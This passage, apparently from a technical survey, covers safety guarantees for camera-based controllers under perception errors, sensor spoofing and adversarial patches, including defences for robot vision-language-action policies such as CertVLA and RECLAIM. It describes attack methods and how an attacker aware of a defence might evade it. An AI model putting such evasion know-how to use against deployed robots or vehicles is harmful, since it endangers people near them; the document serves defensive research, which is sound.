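For the taxiing aircraft, the controller is simple enough that the worst error at each state can be computed exactly, and the whole computation took at most 2 seconds. Lin and colleagues took the error limits from test images and could prove the aircraft safe for 20 seconds with limits that included 99.68 percent of the test errors. The original gains fail at the 99.7 percent limits, which are only slightly wider, so this controller had almost no room for larger errors.

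The analysis also showed how the controllers fail. With a high gain on the offset, a false position estimate makes the aircraft overcorrect and leave the runway. With a high gain on the heading, the aircraft can drift off while its estimated heading makes the path look correct.

Their second test is a lunar rover that drives at 1 m/s in the dark and estimates its position from camera images. The assumed position error grows by 0.1 metres per second in each direction, and turning on the headlights resets it to zero but uses energy. The rover's controller is a neural network trained to imitate a planning algorithm. Lin and colleagues used α,β-CROWN to bound the network's steering for every state and error, which took about 30 minutes. They then treated the steering as a second opponent that could choose any value within those bounds.

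The result gives the longest time the rover can safely drive without lights from each state. A policy based on these times prevented collisions that would otherwise have occurred with both the network and the original planner. Random testing was again misleading for the planner, because simulating 10,000 paths with random errors from each state missed many states from which a collision was possible. The Hamilton–Jacobi method was also more precise than NNV 2.0, an established tool that propagates sets of states. For the same network, NNV's possible collision region was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large.

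RoVer-CoRe needs no camera model, but its guarantee holds only if the errors stay within the limits it assumes. Limits estimated from clean test images don't cover an attack, for the same reason that a δ estimated from clean images doesn't.

### Perception contracts

A single limit on the error ignores the fact that a machine can tolerate large errors in some places and almost none in others. A perception contract allows for this. It assigns to each state x a set M(x) of permitted estimates. Miao and colleagues give two conditions, which for an estimator q, a camera p and environmental conditions z become:

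1. **Conformance.** For every state x in the safe set and every permitted z, the estimate q(p(x, z)) lies in M(x).
2. **Correctness.** For every state x in the safe set and every estimate x̂ in M(x), the next state f(x, k(x̂)) is also in the safe set.

With a safe set h(x) ≥ 0, correctness means that

h(f(x, k(x̂))) ≥ 0 whenever h(x) ≥ 0 and x̂ is in M(x).

This is the discrete-time barrier condition, except that it must hold for every permitted estimate as well as for the true state. If M(x) contains all estimates within δ of x, the condition describes invariance under disturbed observations. The condition involves only the controller, the dynamics and M, not images, so the tools that verify a neural barrier could also check correctness.

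In the wall example, M(x) can vary greatly with the machine's distance from the wall. Suppose the machine uses the standard filter, u = max(−1, −x̂), and sends ten commands per second. It can move at most 10 centimetres in one step, so from 10 centimetres or more away it cannot pass the wall in that step, whatever the estimate. From 5 centimetres, any estimate up to half a metre is safe, and from 1 centimetre, any estimate up to 10 centimetres. At the wall, M(x) must exclude every overestimate. A designer would therefore need to test the estimator mainly on images taken very close to the wall.

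Conformance is the difficult condition because it must hold for every image the camera could record. According to Miao and colleagues, earlier projects built contracts for lane keeping and drone landing from data. For lane keeping, program analysis proved correctness, but the researchers could check conformance only on recorded examples. An attacker who changes the image breaks conformance without invalidating the proof of correctness.

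### Correcting the estimate on the road

A contract starts from the true state, which a moving car doesn't have access to, so Miao and colleagues reverse it. The contract's preimage for a given estimate is the set of all states that could have produced that estimate. They train a Bayesian neural network, which predicts a range of values with their probabilities, to compute this set from recorded data.

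If the set of possible states includes a dangerous one, the controller acts on the riskiest. For example, if a detector in fog estimates that the car ahead is 30 metres away, but the true distance could be anything from 18 to 32 metres, the controller brakes as if it were 18.

Miao and colleagues applied the correction to their 45 unsafe cruise-control scenarios, and it prevented the violation in 33 (73 percent). In the corrected scenarios, the drive took an average of 2.8 percent longer, so the method did not succeed simply by making the car drive very slowly. They link the 12 remaining failures to poor conformance, meaning that the predicted set did not always contain the true state.

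This is good evidence that the correction helps in bad weather, but an attacker can choose the errors. As with the Gaussian process fitted to clean data, the attacker can aim for an estimate whose preimage is small and far from danger.

### What these proofs cover under attack

A proof based on a camera model covers only the images the model can produce, and an attacker who changes pixels usually produces an image outside that set. The taxiing generator computes each image from two state variables and two latent variables, so its images form a surface of at most four dimensions in a 128-dimensional space, with one dimension per pixel. Almost any pixel change, even of a single grey level, produces an image that is not on that surface.

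The proof covers attacks that act only through conditions in the camera model. For example, a proof for all heights of the sun still applies if someone shines a lamp that has exactly the same effect as a higher sun, even if the lamp flickers. Similarly, a proof for a geometric model that includes camera rotation would cover someone knocking the camera, up to the angle in the proof. The model would have to explicitly include stickers, projected lane lines or PGD perturbations for a proof to cover them.

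The margin used by Ma and colleagues could be enlarged to include small pixel changes. If every real image is within ε₁ of a generated one and the attacker changes each pixel by at most ε₂, the attacked image is within ε₁ + ε₂ of the generated one. A proof with this larger margin would cover both the attack and the camera model's error.

The model's error is likely to be the bigger obstacle. Its typical error on the colour braking images is 30 grey levels, so ε₁ would probably have to be at least 30, six times the 5 levels used in the taxiing attack. On images of the same size, the certified classifier in the verification competition was provably robust at 8 grey levels for only about a third of the test images. A proof with a margin of 30 or more therefore seems infeasible for this model.

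Training the camera model to generate images that lead the controller to the right actions doesn't remove the problem. Geng and colleagues found that when they gave this goal too much weight, the modelled paths stayed accurate while the squared image error grew to as much as 10.8 times its original value. Two images can lead to the same action and still respond very differently to the same perturbation, so a controller that tolerates perturbations of the generated image may not tolerate them on the real one.

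A designer could instead use RoVer-CoRe or a perception contract before deployment to establish how large an error the loop tolerates at each state. Bound propagation can then check at runtime whether the error on the current image could exceed that limit, and trigger a fallback if it could. This avoids the camera model, but it relies on the same assumptions about the clean error and the attacker as GUARDIAN, and it needs a fallback that is safe without the camera.

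## Patches and spoofed sensors

GUARDIAN and the other methods that bound the estimation error under attack assume that the attacker changes each pixel by at most a small amount ε. A printed patch can change pixels by far more than ε, and a spoofed position sensor can report any value. A controller can withstand such attacks only if it also has information that the attacker hasn't corrupted, either from the rest of the image or from other sensors.

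### When the error has no useful bound

*PatchCURE* (2023), a study of defences for image classifiers, allows a patch to contain any pixel values and appear anywhere in the image. A per-pixel bound covers all such patches only if ε is 1, the whole brightness range. Every possible image then lies within the bound, so GUARDIAN would have to find an action that is safe for every estimate the network can produce.

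Randomized smoothing has the same problem. A 50-by-50-pixel colour patch contains 7,500 values, so its Euclidean norm can reach about 87, hundreds of times the radius of 0.25 in the earlier examples.

A small patch can cause large errors. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) cites an attack that covered 2 percent of each photograph and reduced a classifier's accuracy to zero. In the earlier example of an estimator with 128 pixel weights, changing four pixels from black to white can move the estimate by 8 metres.

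An error this large can leave a barrier filter without a safe action. The machine that drifts outwards between −1 and 1 already had no safe action for some estimates once δ exceeded 0.577. If a spoofed sensor is the only source of information, its reading is compatible with every state, including states at opposite edges of a runway, which need opposite rudder.

### Three range sensors, one of them wrong

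Suppose the machine at the wall has three range sensors, and its designer assumes that an attacker can corrupt at most one. The true distance is 1 metre. Sensors A and B report 1 metre, and the corrupted sensor C reports 3. The filter doesn't know which sensor is wrong, so it compares every pair:

- A and B agree on 1 metre.
- A and C contradict each other.
- B and C contradict each other.

At least one pair of sensors must be unspoofed, so the true distance is among the values on which some pair agrees. The only such value is 1 metre, and the filter requires u ≥ −1. Averaging the three readings would have given 1.67 metres, and a larger error in the spoofed reading would have moved the average further.

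Unspoofed sensors are also noisy. If their readings can be off by 5 centimetres, two of them can differ by 10, so the filter has to accept pairs that differ by that much. For example, if A reads 1.05 metres, B reads 0.95 and a spoofed C reads 1.15, the filter can accept A and C and use their average, 1.10. But every pair includes an unspoofed sensor, so any accepted distance is within 5 centimetres of an unspoofed reading and within 10 of the true distance. However false its reading, the spoofed sensor can cause an error of at most 10 centimetres, which a measurement-robust filter can handle.

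If there are only two sensors and they read 1 and 3 metres, either could be right. The filter can still require the barrier condition for both readings, which gives u ≥ −1 and keeps the machine safe. This doesn't always work. If the machine that drifts outwards has two sensors reading 0.8 and −0.8, the first reading requires u ≤ −0.575 and the second requires u ≥ 0.575, so no u satisfies both.

If the attacker corrupts two of the three range sensors and both report 3 metres, the filter discards the uncorrupted sensor's reading and accepts 3 metres as the only plausible distance, which is wrong by 2 metres. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which studies learned controllers for radio networks, notes that a safety guarantee can fail abruptly in this way even when the recovered state loses accuracy gradually.

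### How much redundancy is enough

Most machines have sensors that measure different quantities, and the filter may need several successive readings to determine the state. A system is r-sparse observable if the remaining sensors still determine the state after the removal of any r sensors. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, summarise what this means for linear systems with at most s corrupted sensors:

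| Redundancy | Plausible states |
|---|---|
| Not s-sparse observable | possibly infinitely many |
| s-sparse observable | finitely many |
| 2s-sparse observable | only the true state |

A value of 2s is enough because at most s of the p sensors are corrupted, so any group of p − s sensors includes at least p − 2s uncorrupted ones. These determine the state by themselves, so a state that fits the whole group's readings must be the true one.

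With less redundancy, two different states can produce the same readings on some set of p − 2s sensors. The attacker corrupts half of the other 2s sensors so that their readings match the false state, while the readings from the other half match the true one. The data then cannot reveal which half is corrupted.

Checking every group can take too long. If 2 of 5 sensors may be corrupted, there are 10 groups, but if 5 of 20 may be, there are 15,504. Tan and colleagues avoid the full search by splitting a linear system into simpler parts and comparing the sensors for each part. They then compute a conservative bound on the barrier condition without reconstructing every plausible state. This is faster, but the filter may correct the controller more than necessary.

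### Fault-tolerant neural barriers

*Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems under Sensor Faults* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural barrier for this problem. The designer lists the possible attack patterns, which are sets of sensors that an attacker might corrupt together. For each pattern i, an extended Kalman filter, which combines measurements with the equations of motion, estimates the state as x̂ᵢ without using the suspect sensors. If pattern i is the real one, x̂ᵢ stays within γᵢ of the true state with high probability.

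The safety filter then looks for one action u that satisfies the following condition for every pattern:

L_f h(x̂ᵢ) + L_g h(x̂ᵢ) u − γᵢ‖∇h(x̂ᵢ)Kᵢcᵢ‖ + nᵢ + h(x̂ᵢ) − h̄ᵢ ≥ 0.

The new terms have the following meanings:

- γᵢ‖∇h(x̂ᵢ)Kᵢcᵢ‖ is a margin for the estimation error. The matrix cᵢ converts a state into the readings of the trusted sensors, and Kᵢ determines how strongly new readings correct the estimate.
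- nᵢ accounts for the effect of random measurement noise on h.
- h̄ᵢ is the largest value of h within a distance γᵢ of the boundary, so an estimate with h(x̂ᵢ) above h̄ᵢ guarantees that the true state is inside.

If no action satisfies all the conditions, the filter tries to rule out patterns. When the estimates for two patterns differ by more than a set threshold, it compares both with a third estimate that ignores the suspect sensors of both patterns, and drops the pattern whose estimate is too far from the third. The sensors left after removing those of any two patterns must therefore be enough to estimate the state, much like the 2s condition.

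Let ℓ(x) be positive in the permitted region and negative outside. The training loss adds up three penalties over sampled states:

- max(0, ℓ) · max(0, −h), for permitted states that the barrier excludes,
- max(0, −ℓ) · max(0, h), for forbidden states that it includes,
- the violation of the condition above near the boundary, for every pattern.

The theorem states that the system stays in the permitted region with a chosen probability under any listed pattern. It assumes zero loss on infinitely dense samples. It also assumes that, near the boundary, a single action is safe for all the estimates that are close enough together for the filter to keep. The loss doesn't check the second assumption, because it evaluates all the patterns at the same sampled state rather than at the different estimates an attack would produce.

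Zhang and colleagues simulated a robot that had to avoid a pedestrian and a spacecraft that had to keep a safe distance from another spacecraft. An ordinary neural barrier failed in both cases, while the fault-tolerant one kept the system safe. But the spacecraft's barrier was trained on only 4,096 samples in six dimensions. On average, only about four of them would fall inside the forbidden sphere around the other spacecraft, so a loss near zero is weak evidence that the barrier is valid.

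The attack patterns also made both tests easier than they appear. The attacker could corrupt only the second copy of one of two position readings, and the designer knew which copies were at risk. A filter that always ignored both second copies would still have had a complete set of uncorrupted measurements. The tests therefore show that the ordinary barrier is vulnerable, but not that the more complicated method is necessary.

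### Secure safety filters on a vehicle and a drone

A secure safety filter makes no list of suspect sensors and assumes only that at most s are corrupted. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks*, extend the approach to nonlinear systems in four steps:

1. For every group of all but s sensors, the filter uses recent readings to estimate a past state.
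2. It simulates the motion from that state to the present with the known control commands. If the simulated readings don't match the recorded ones, it discards the estimate.
3. The end points of the remaining simulations are the plausible current states.
4. The filter picks the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies h(f(x, u)) ≥ h(x) − γ(h(x)) + c for every plausible x.

The function γ controls how quickly h may fall, and the margin c covers the motion between two control commands. With noise or an approximate model, each plausible state becomes a small region, and the filter needs an additional margin. If the sensors left after removing any 2s of them can always determine a past state to within δ, all the plausible past states lie within 4δ of the true one.

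With 2s-sparse observability and an exact model, the plausible state is unique, so a valid barrier always provides a safe action. If the system has only s-sparse observability, the theorem applies only if the filter always finds a safe action, which Tan and colleagues acknowledge is generally hard to check in advance.

Their simulation has only the weaker kind of redundancy. A vehicle has to stay within 3 metres of a centreline, and five sensors measure its two position coordinates, its distance and direction from a fixed point, and its heading. Any three are usually enough to determine the state. The attacker spoofs both position coordinates to describe a realistic path with a slightly different starting direction, so checking only whether the position readings describe a possible motion would not expose the attack. The remote controller estimates that the vehicle is on course while it is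 actually leaving the 3-metre limit. With the secure filter, which reads all five sensors, the vehicle stays within the limit.

In *Secure Safety Filter*, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) used a real drone to test a version of their filter for linear systems with bounded noise. The drone had to stay inside a square of 6 by 6 metres. The filter received two copies of each horizontal position and velocity reading, and the attacker changed one copy of one position reading. With an ordinary safety filter, the drone left the square when the attacker fixed the reading at 2.5 metres, multiplied it by 0.25 or added 1.5 metres. After the researchers switched on the secure filter, the drone returned to the square and stayed there.

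In the hardware test, the drone's second set of sensor readings was an exact software copy of the first, so the two sets had no independent noise or drift. The attacks were also simple and not optimised against the secure filter. When the filter found no action that was safe for all plausible states, it commanded zero velocity, which is a sensible fallback for a hovering drone but not for a car at motorway speed.

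### Several cameras, one patch

The redundancy argument depends on how many sensors one attack can corrupt. Three cameras behind the same windscreen record the same patch on the road. If they feed similar networks, their estimates may all be wrong in the same direction, like the two range sensors that both reported 3 metres. The designer can't assume s = 1 in that case, and a fourth camera beside the others would not help.

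Using a different network for each camera could make their errors less similar, as with an ensemble of unrelated vision models. But even if patches made for one network rarely fool the others in tests, a single patch might still fool them all.

A camera that doesn't have the patch in view, or a sensor that isn't a camera, is more independent, but it also has to measure the right quantity. The drone's velocity readings can't replace a position reading, because the drone can have the same velocity anywhere in the square. A car's gyroscope can measure how far the car has turned but not where the lane lines are. Satellite positioning with a detailed map could supply the missing position, although an attacker may be able to spoof that too.

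### Using uncertainty to limit a road patch

Other defences try to detect when the camera has become unreliable. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (Jiao, Liang and colleagues, 2021) describes a defence of OpenPilot against the road patch that Sato and colleagues developed. The lane detector's confidence fell sharply as the car approached the patch, and the defence used this drop as a warning.

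After the alarm, a second network runs 20 times with different neurons switched off at random. The spread of its predictions, combined with the noise it predicts in the data, gives a standard deviation for each point on the lane lines. The planner then relies less on the original path and more on lane boundaries adjusted for this uncertainty. The car also brakes, and the system can reuse its most confident lane detection from the previous 0.35 seconds.

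In a driving simulator, the patch made the original system drift 0.8 to 1.2 metres sideways, enough to cross the lane line. With the defence, the deviation was 0.1 to 0.4 metres, a reduction of 55 to 91 percent depending on the patch. On recorded highway images, where the defence could not slow the car, it still reduced the deviation by about 67 percent, so slowing doesn't explain the whole improvement.

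These measured results are good, but they give no guarantee. The planner allows for an error of one standard deviation, and even ordinary normally distributed errors exceed that about a third of the time. The attack was also designed for the original OpenPilot, so the tests included no patch optimised to keep the confidence high and avoid setting off the alarm.

### Masking the image twice

In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) found that an attacker with full knowledge of the system could use simple attacks to break most defences that clean up the image before classification. They proposed the first certified defence against patches, based on bound propagation. According to *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, this defence worked well for handwritten digits but poorly for small colour photographs.

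Later certified defences rely on a patch covering only part of the image. They hide different regions in turn and check whether the classifier's label stays the same. A robot's actions are continuous, so they rarely match exactly from one masked copy to the next, even when the original image is clean. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (2022) adapts certified classifiers to continuous outputs, but only for attacks on the training data.

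Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CertVLA*, extend masking to robot actions. The attacker may fill one region of each camera image with any pixels, provided that it fits in a square of known size, and may move it between images. The defender uses a fixed set of masks, at least one of which covers the patch wherever it is. Let Aᵢ be the robot's planned actions when mask i hides part of the image, and Aᵢⱼ the actions when masks i and j are both applied. The robot carries out Aᵢ with a certificate if, for every second mask j,

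d(Aᵢⱼ, Aᵢ) ≤ τ(Qᵢⱼ + c).

Here d measures the difference between two plans, Qᵢⱼ is the usual difference for that pair of masks on clean images, and c is a tiny constant. The tolerance τ is set from clean test runs so that, by the conformal argument, a new clean run passes all its checks with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent.

One of the second masks, j, must cover the patch. With masks i and j applied, the attacked image is identical to the clean one, so the attacker can't influence Aᵢⱼ. Since Aᵢ agrees with the result for every second mask, it agrees with this one, even though the robot doesn't know which mask covers the patch. The check resembles 2s-sparse observability with s = 1, because the plan has to survive the removal of any two regions.

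The certificate covers every patch of the permitted size, including one designed by an attacker who knows the defence. But an attacker can still prevent the robot from obtaining a certificate. If no mask passes, CertVLA falls back to an uncertified action. A designer could make the robot stop instead, where stopping is safe. The checks also take a lot of computation. With 36 masks, one decision would require processing at least 37 masked images and up to 1,332.

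A certified action isn't necessarily safe. It is close to the action the robot would have taken on a clean image with two parts masked, and that action could still cause a collision if a mask hides an obstacle. Lu and colleagues prove that the robot completes its task, but only on the assumption that it would also do so with the masked images.

A barrier filter could use the masks differently. Suppose an estimator is accurate to within e on clean images with any one mask applied. Since at least one mask removes the patch, at least one masked estimate is within e of the true state. The filter could therefore require the barrier condition at every state within e of any masked estimate. The patch could still make the other estimates conflict, so the filter might find no action that meets the condition for all of them. A limited literature search found no test of this combination.

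### Repairing images for robot policies

Most recent defences for robot policies are supported only by test results. In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) retrain the part of the policy that processes images so that clean and patched images produce similar features. They report that this reduced task failures in simulation.

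*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the policy unchanged and tries to remove the patch from the image. It looks for regions that attract an unusual amount of the network's attention, after allowing for the robot's own arm. It tries blurring, greying out or filling in each region, then keeps the edit that most reduces this attention without making the next action much less certain. The table gives the percentage of simulated household tasks that the robots completed.

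| Policy | Patch designed to | No attack | Attack | Attack with RECLAIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | change actions as much as possible | 68.8 | 0.0 | 52.9 |
| OpenVLA | disrupt image features | 68.8 | 3.3 | 53.8 |
| OpenVLA | transfer between policies | 68.8 | 0.0 | 54.6 |
| OpenVLA | disrupt the direction of movement | 68.8 | 8.8 | 38.3 |
| NORA | change actions as much as possible | 61.3 | 37.1 | 40.1 |

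The defence recovered much of OpenVLA's performance but had little effect on NORA, a second robot policy. The NORA comparison may involve unequal numbers of runs, because 40.1 percent isn't a whole number of successes out of the 240 runs used for the other attack conditions.

The repairs can interfere with normal operation. When the image contained a harmless grey square, the defence reduced success on long tasks from 53 to 28 percent. It also ran a full search every 20 control steps, and each search took almost 6 seconds. A simulator can be paused during the search, but a real arm would have to stop or keep moving with an old repair.

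Zhu and colleagues generated the patches in advance and did not optimise them against the defence. An attacker who knew how the defence worked could try to spread the network's attention more evenly, or make the useful parts of the scene look more suspicious than the patch.
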